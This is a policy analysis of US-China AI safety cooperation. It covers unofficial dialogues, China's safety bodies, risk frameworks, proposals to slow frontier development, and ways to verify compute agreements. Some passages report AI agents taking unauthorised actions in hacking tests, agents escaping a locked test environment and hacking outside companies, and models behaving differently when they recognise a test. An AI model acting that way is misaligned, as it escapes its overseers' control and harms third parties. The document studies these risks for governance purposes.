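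In Dubai in November 2025, participants worked through scenarios about non-state actors and AI systems that behave inconsistently, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025). Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round* (2026) describes the next round, which more than 40 people attended in Munich in February 2026. Participants at both meetings discussed what "loss of control" means and how to sort AI risks into tiers. These discussions are useful preparation for officials, because the two governments have since agreed to warn each other about AI incidents without publicly defining an incident.

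Other groups cover AI as one subject among several. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations brought experts and former officials to Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Busan. They discussed chips, AI and closer contact between the governments, according to its *Consensus Agreement* (2025). A December meeting in Beijing dealt with AI's effect on nuclear security, according to CUSEF (2025), the Hong Kong foundation that supported it. In August 2026 Chinese government agencies joined the Asia Society and others for a "Track 1.5" dialogue, which mixes officials with private experts (MLex, *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation*, 2026).

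### What governments took up

The most likely case of unofficial dialogue influencing the two governments is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* lists agreement on the same principle among the results of its dialogue with Tsinghua. But American policy already required human involvement, so the dialogue may have made it easier to agree on the statement without being the source of the idea.

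Other official actions and statements also match topics from the unofficial dialogues. In July 2025 Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and institutes at Oxford and Tsinghua held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Fourteen months later, the two governments agreed on their incident channel. Bessent's stated aim in May 2026, to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, had been a theme in Dubai, Munich and London. In July 2026 Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

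None of this proves influence, since Bessent was already worried about what Anthropic's Mythos could do to American banks, and anyone familiar with the Cold War might have thought of a hotline.

The evidence of access to officials is stronger, at least in China. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) records that the city's party secretary, Politburo member Chen Jining, met the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and other experts. The IDAIS organisers say they presented their statements to senior Chinese officials in 2024 and 2025, but they report no such meetings in Washington. One reason may be that they held two of their dialogues in China and none in the United States.

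David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, argues in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that outsiders can explore ideas for officials, who have no time for 100 hours of discussion or 50-page studies. Governments can then adopt the ideas or deny any connection with them, he says. This is a sensible use of unofficial talks, but it makes their influence nearly impossible to measure, because a government can also adopt an idea without acknowledging where it came from.

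### China's safety institutions

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris summit, calls itself China's counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network of existing bodies, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, with Tsinghua at its centre. Leading figures include Andrew Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet.

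CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. It does not appear to test models itself, though several of its members do. In July 2025 an official at China's main planning agency said publicly that CnAISDA's founders had set it up with government support. CnAISDA would be an awkward partner for CAISI, the American testing center, because CnAISDA's representatives don't run the tests.

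Shanghai AI Laboratory would be a better technical partner. Its director, Zhou Bowen, promotes a "45-degree law", which holds that safety should improve as fast as ability, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. In July 2025 the laboratory published a risk framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that advises on AI safety and reports on it in English. It covers seven dangers:

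- hacking
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that runs without human control
- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

For each danger, the framework sets a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for unacceptable risk. Models below the yellow line can be released normally. Models between the two lines need stronger safeguards and a restricted release, and developers should suspend work on or withdraw any model that crosses the red line. The laboratory tested 18 leading models and found none over a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow lines for biological and chemical risks.

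### Safety testing at Chinese and American companies

The Shanghai framework resembles the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which also tie stronger safeguards to thresholds of dangerous ability. But the American companies wrote their policies for their own models. There is no public sign that DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba uses the Shanghai framework to decide what to release.

Seventeen Chinese companies signed CAICT's voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and five more had joined by July 2025. The signatories promise to set up safety teams, test their models and protect their data. The revised version also mentions risks in "frontier fields" but does not define them. Concordia AI, which is generally sympathetic to Chinese safety efforts, found the companies' disclosures "relatively generic".

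The leading American companies usually publish long reports with their new models, including results on hacking and biological weapons. Chinese companies' reports have mostly covered ability and ordinary safety. DeepSeek published more than most in September 2025, when its R1 paper in Nature included safety tests and rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. But CAISI staff easily bypassed DeepSeek's safeguards in tests published that month, so the moderate rating is little evidence of resistance to deliberate attack.

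More testing doesn't make American models safe. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled hacking tests, according to *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026). But outsiders know about those failures because someone looked for them and published the results.

### Topics that concern both countries

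*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for subjects worth discussing by comparing 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024, including laws, government standards and company papers. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. They read the documents in their original languages, picked out 430 passages and labelled each by the risk or policy it discussed. Two of them separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic, then settled differences between their judgments by discussion.

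| Agreement | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; unexplainable decisions; dangerous abilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
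| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on inputs such as chips and data; liability; trial schemes |

Agreement is strongest on fairly uncontroversial topics, such as the need for reliable AI. Dangerous abilities matter more, but the two countries often used similar words for different things when discussing them. CAICT tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, but classed it as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. American officials asked whether a model would help someone build a weapon more than an internet search would. A model that refused to name a poison could pass the Chinese test and still fail the American one by helping a chemist fix a failed experiment.

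Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that governments discuss tests for such abilities and ways to keep advanced models from non-state actors. They suggest that standards bodies handle ordinary product safety and that unofficial dialogues take up newer ideas, such as using AI to test AI.

The study's main weakness is its age. About 85 percent of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from an order by President Biden that Trump revoked in January 2025. Agreement on bias has probably shrunk since then, because Trump told officials in his action plan to remove references to diversity and misinformation from a federal risk framework that the study relied on. Agreement on dangerous abilities has probably grown, since the plan and China's voluntary safety framework of September 2025 both cover AI help with weapons.

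### Which research rivals can share

A topic can matter to both countries and still be unsafe to work on together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether joint research would advance dangerous abilities, expose secrets or give a partner openings to do harm. For dangerous abilities, it considers separately whether the work would advance the world's best AI and whether it would help a rival catch up. The table summarizes the findings for four areas.

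| Area | Dangerous abilities | Secrets | Openings for harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems) | Low risk in most cases | Inspectors might learn about a data center's chips and security | A partner could hide a flaw that lets it cheat | Easier to share |
| Protocols (agreed procedures and standards) | Minimal, because they record existing knowledge | Little, if they avoid national security | A country could bend standards to favour its own companies | Easier to share |
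| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Could help to build stronger models | Depends on how far it uses existing national systems | Misuse of computing power; hidden backdoors | Harder |
| Evaluations (tests of ability and safety) | Ways to draw out a model's full ability can also improve it | High for hacking tests, low for tests of bias | Joint tests may give a partner access to models | Harder |

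Sharing safety technology with a rival has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and the United States was safer if Soviet weapons had them.

Each of the four areas is too broad to judge as simply safe or unsafe to share. British testers have already published their evaluation software, so sharing that kind of infrastructure discloses nothing new, but a detailed protocol for protecting a model's parameters from theft could reveal weaknesses in the defences. Bucknall and colleagues recognise such differences within each area. They did not try to estimate benefits, so the research that is safest to share may not be the most useful.

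Under protocols, they proposed a common definition of an AI incident, with rules on which incidents to report and to whom. This looks more useful now than when they proposed it, because the governments' incident channel appears to lack both. Unofficial groups could draft the definition and rules without access to anybody's models.

Supporters of dialogue wrote much of this research, which is a reason to examine the case against sharing more closely. Saad Siddiqui, a lead contributor to both papers, works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, and Bengio co-wrote the second paper.

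### Leaks and delay

Critics worry that safety talks will teach a rival how to build better AI. Safety research has led to better AI before. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as a way to make AI follow human wishes, and it also made chatbots far more useful. Chinese companies would probably gain more than American ones from any know-how that leaked, because they are behind.

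The risk depends on what people discuss. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on testing for loss of control, handling models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and building closed test environments that a model cannot escape (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). Some of that knowledge could help a developer train better agents, but much less than the millions of answers that Chinese companies allegedly collected from Claude. A definition of "loss of control" would not help. For more sensitive work, Dong, who teaches at Tsinghua, argues that independent checks need not expose a model's parameters or trade secrets.

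The other common objection is that China uses dialogue to look responsible while it catches up. Singer and colleagues lend this some support, as they think Beijing backs CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in global discussions. But unofficial talks can give China time to catch up only if they lead the United States to hold back, and there is little sign of that. Washington tightened its chip controls in December 2024 while such meetings were under way. When it let Nvidia sell the H20 again in July 2025, Lutnick linked the decision to rare earths, not to AI safety.

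A more serious worry is that both countries will substitute talking for safety work. Ryan Hass, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, said on Brookings' podcast that sudden progress sometimes follows meetings that seem to achieve nothing. He may be right, but a dialogue that was making no progress would look the same for years. Chinese companies publishing their test results, or an American testing center resuming publication of its own, would be better evidence of progress than another joint statement.

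## Proposals for both countries to slow down, and how compliance could be checked

Shared safety research and an incident channel would leave both countries free to develop AI as fast as they can, but many people want development to slow. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes a poll from early October 2026 in which 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. The usual objection to slowing down is that it would be too risky for either country to go first. Whether that objection holds depends on how dangerous fast development is and whether each country could check what the other was doing.

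### Two versions of the race

Suppose two countries each choose between racing and "pacing", which means developing AI slowly enough to keep it safe. The table shows what one country gets from each combination of choices.

| | The other country paces | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Racing earns a country 4 instead of 3 if the other country paces, and 1 instead of 0 if the other country races. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 if both had paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

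Suppose that a country racing alone could lose control of its AI in an accident that would harm everyone, and that this risk lowers the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2. The other payoffs stay the same. If p is the chance that the other country paces, pacing is worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Pacing is better when p is more than one-half, so each country would pace if it thought the other would probably pace too.

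Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is this second game, which they call a trust dilemma. By "superintelligence" they mean AI far better than humans at nearly everything, not the Trump administration's broader "super intelligence". They assume, as supporters of racing do, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, its rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's army would also endanger the country that built it if it escaped control.

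This is a good reply to anyone who wants a crash programme to build superintelligence, but a weaker one to people who expect AI to strengthen armies and economies gradually. They want to stay ahead even though they don't believe there is a point at which one country wins.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model that contains both games. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, and they measure the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely. By a simple calculation, even a country certain to win would lose on average by racing if a catastrophe were more than about 5.7 times (0.85 / 0.15) as bad as winning safely was good.

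In this model, both countries pause out of self-interest if they think a catastrophe would do enough harm. If they think it would do little harm, both race, especially if they are nearly level. In between, the outcome may depend on trust, or the leader may pause while the country behind races to overtake it, which is what American opponents of a pause fear.

Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, or the harm it would do. The 15 percent figure comes from surveys in which AI researchers disagreed widely. Governments act on their own beliefs about the danger, so if Washington and Beijing estimate it differently, they face different incentives.

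In the trust dilemma, inspections make each country more confident that the other is pacing, and confidence above 50 percent is enough to make pacing the better choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, that confidence only makes racing more tempting, so an agreement also needs penalties. If inspectors catch a racing country half the time and the penalty is 2 points, the expected loss of 1 point cancels the gain from racing. If they catch it more often, pacing becomes the best choice.

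### What the proposals ask of China

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

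The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the ability to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down now. They therefore asked nothing specific of China, though an international effort would achieve little without China.

That autumn, Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which set out three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, democratic governments would agree on limits, and those governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation to support these steps. The main new idea is a waiting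 period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to help develop the next one.

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". China would have to slow down while Washington kept limiting its access to chips, and it is hard to see why Beijing would accept. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place unless the alternative is worse, and suggests threatening to throttle China's trade. But Beijing responded to American pressure in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports, and it could do so again.

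The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence to escape human control, has drafted a treaty that would stop frontier development. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban any new training run of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so nobody could train a model like it again, though people could keep using existing models.

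The treaty would require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Running at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the upper limit on training computation. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, in about four years a training run at the lower limit would produce a model as good as one trained at the upper limit today.

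China would have to stop training frontier models, disclose where its chips are and admit inspectors. In return, the United States would give up its lead and share control of the treaty's executive council with China. In that respect, MIRI offers Beijing more than Amodei does. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to deter both countries from trying to dominate others through AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed close to dominance, its rivals would sabotage its AI project. They might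 start by secretly corrupting its training, then openly attack a data center's cooling or power supply, and use missiles only as a last resort.

The three think this is already the situation, so China need not sign anything. To keep it stable, they want both countries to build large data centers far from cities, avoid fortifying them, and make clear how they would escalate. Both would also have a reason to accept inspections, because these could show a rival that a data center was only serving ordinary customers.

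Deterrence of this kind requires a limit that both sides can recognize, but the early weeks of training may look the same for a dangerous model as for a better chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks that leave few signs, because these are less likely to start a wider conflict, but a company that mistakes sabotage for a software fault will fix the fault and carry on. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats mutual sabotage as a possible default, but says only that the consequences would hopefully be large enough to restrain countries.

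### Responses from China

No Chinese ministry or leading AI company appears to have publicly answered any of these four proposals. The closest thing to a response came from a research center at Fudan University in Shanghai, which summarised an earlier policy essay Amodei published in June 2026. The summary described his central proposal as a coalition of the United States and its allies that would tighten chip controls and help secure democratic leadership in AI. Readers who know that essay are unlikely to take his later call for coordination as a friendly offer.

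Xi has called for human control, and companies were asked at the Shanghai conference in July to develop frontier models "with prudence". Both statements are compatible with slowing down, but neither commits China to it. Several Chinese scientists have gone further in unofficial dialogues by supporting delays for models with strong hacking abilities. Chinese companies, including Moonshot, have so far shown no sign of holding back.

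*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If Beijing isn't in that race, it would give up little by promising not to build superintelligence. Promising to slow down frontier models in general would be a much bigger sacrifice, because Chinese companies are still trying to catch up.

### Checking what the other country is doing

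An agreement to slow down would have to work even if a well-funded government tried to cheat. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed methods for detecting such cheating. They recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centers, because so few companies can make advanced chips. The table is based mainly on their survey.

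| Method | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Smuggled or undeclared chips | Ready, if governments grant access |
| Analysts watch electricity use | Small sites, or training disguised as other work | Useful for finding large sites, unreliable for telling what chips are doing |
| Inspectors check a data center's records by repeating some of its work | Training hidden in hours that nobody checked | Needs a computing site that both countries trust |
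| Operators slow the links between groups of chips | Training methods that need little communication | Needs only minor changes to existing equipment |
| Secure processors record what each chip computes | Tampering by a capable government | Not ready |
| Inspectors interview staff and protect whistleblowers | Projects whose staff stay silent | Ready, with long precedent |

China would have trouble declaring its chips accurately even if it wanted to, because smuggled Nvidia chips make up a large share of its computing power and their owners have good reason to hide them from Beijing as well as Washington. Inspectors would also have to watch the factories that make Huawei's chips. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume the other is hiding some chips, so they propose that intelligence agencies and police look for undeclared ones too.

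Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites would easily spot an undeclared data center, while Scher and Thiergart think finding one may be difficult. The difficulty depends on the site's size. Huawei's site at Horinger draws about 170 megawatts, which is hard to hide. The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek's V3 would have needed only about 3 megawatts, no more than a modest factory uses.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. A data center could log every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample elsewhere to check whether the results matched. They would then add up the hours they could not account for. A site with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. Training V3 took about 2.8 million, or 3.2 percent of that, so inspectors would have to account for nearly 97 percent of the site's chip-hours to rule out one secret run of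 the same size. Even that might not be enough, because a cheat could spread the work across several sites.

Slowing the links between chips would be less intrusive, because inspectors would not need to see any code. Chips in a group of perhaps 128 could exchange data freely with one another but have only a narrow connection to the outside. That connection could still carry answers to users, which are a few kilobytes of text each. But it would make training a model of V3's size across many such groups impractically slow, because the chips would have to repeatedly share adjustments to 671 billion parameters, or about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each.

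This method works less well for reinforcement learning, because most of the computing power goes to the model's attempts at problems, which look very much like answers to users. Scher and Thiergart concentrated on the first stage of training and noted that agreements might later have to cover the other stages. Covering those stages has become much more important since they wrote, as Moonshot's use of reinforcement learning to improve K3 shows.

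Recording devices could close some of these gaps. In one design, a secure processor next to each AI chip saves snapshots of the chip's memory, which inspectors can compare with the job the operator declared. A sealed enclosure destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They warned that most of the methods in their survey needed years of research.

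The methods that are ready now are the ones governments like least. American inspectors would have to visit Alibaba's data centers, and Chinese inspectors Google's, where they might learn much more than the number of chips. Interviews are less intrusive and could work well, because Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the research the treaty would restrict. But an engineer in China who reported a secret state project to foreign inspectors would take an enormous risk.

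### Whether the United States could pause alone

A country far enough ahead could slow down without an agreement and keep its lead. Anthropic has tried this on a small scale. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

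The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thought the model behind that figure slightly underestimated the effect. The estimate is so small because Anthropic postponed just one training run, and its staff and existing models can keep improving algorithms and running experiments in the meantime.

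However, how long dangerous capabilities are delayed is a poor measure of what Anthropic wanted from the six weeks. If the company uses that time to protect its model from theft, the pause could be worthwhile even if those capabilities arrive on the same date. The estimate also suggests that delays of this kind do almost no harm in the competition with China.

Waiting periods would have a larger effect. The table compares Lifland's estimates with those in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

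| Wait before a new model may help with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The two sets of results agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the AI Futures Project's model. Both also depend on the assumption that companies wait after every improvement. Gould and Bostock explain that research would continue during each wait, using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

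If American companies alone waited 60 days each time, the total delay of about four months would use up most or all of their present lead in publicly available models. Chinese companies might not gain the full four months, since they learn from American models and are short of chips. The lead therefore allows delays of weeks, and perhaps a few months, but not the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Scher and colleagues similarly estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause.

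Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, which makes an agreement with China close to essential. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to show Beijing it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing. This plan trades the American lead for a chance at a deal, and it is a reasonable bet only if Beijing would respond within a few months.

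### The case that slowing down helps China

In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed it would be safe. The American Enterprise Institute replied that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues recount. The institute pointed to Alibaba's Eddie Wu, who it said had announced a plan for superintelligence shortly after the statement. Wu had spoken the month before, but this error hardly weakens the point that a Chinese company was pursuing superintelligence.

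Anthropic, Amodei's company, accepts much of this argument. In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, it wrote that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The danger would be greatest if AI greatly speeds up AI research. If the best models doubled the pace of research, a company with a six-month lead would do a year's worth of ordinary research before its rival got the same help. A pause at the wrong moment could therefore cause a setback far longer than the pause itself.

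American companies would find it hard to secretly break an agreement to slow down, because they have employees who talk to reporters and investors who expect announcements. A secret project would be easier to run in China, and the verification tools that might expose it are mostly unfinished.

These arguments are strong against a long pause by the United States alone, but hardly anyone in this debate supports one. Even Bauschard (2026), who criticizes the race story in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small lead in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. The arguments are much weaker against short delays. The United States has far more computing power than China, so a delay of a few weeks would not let Chinese companies build a commanding lead.

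American companies have also kept advancing their AI. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

Neither government has publicly proposed a joint slowdown to the other, so the claim that China makes one impossible remains untested. Trump opposes global rules on AI, and Beijing has not had to say what it would accept. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, considered a sweeping agreement unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the new official dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI ability and to prepare verification measures. Neither step would require the countries to slow down. If they later wanted to slow down but had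 not prepared verification measures, they would have to wait years for the less intrusive tools or let in each other's inspectors at once.
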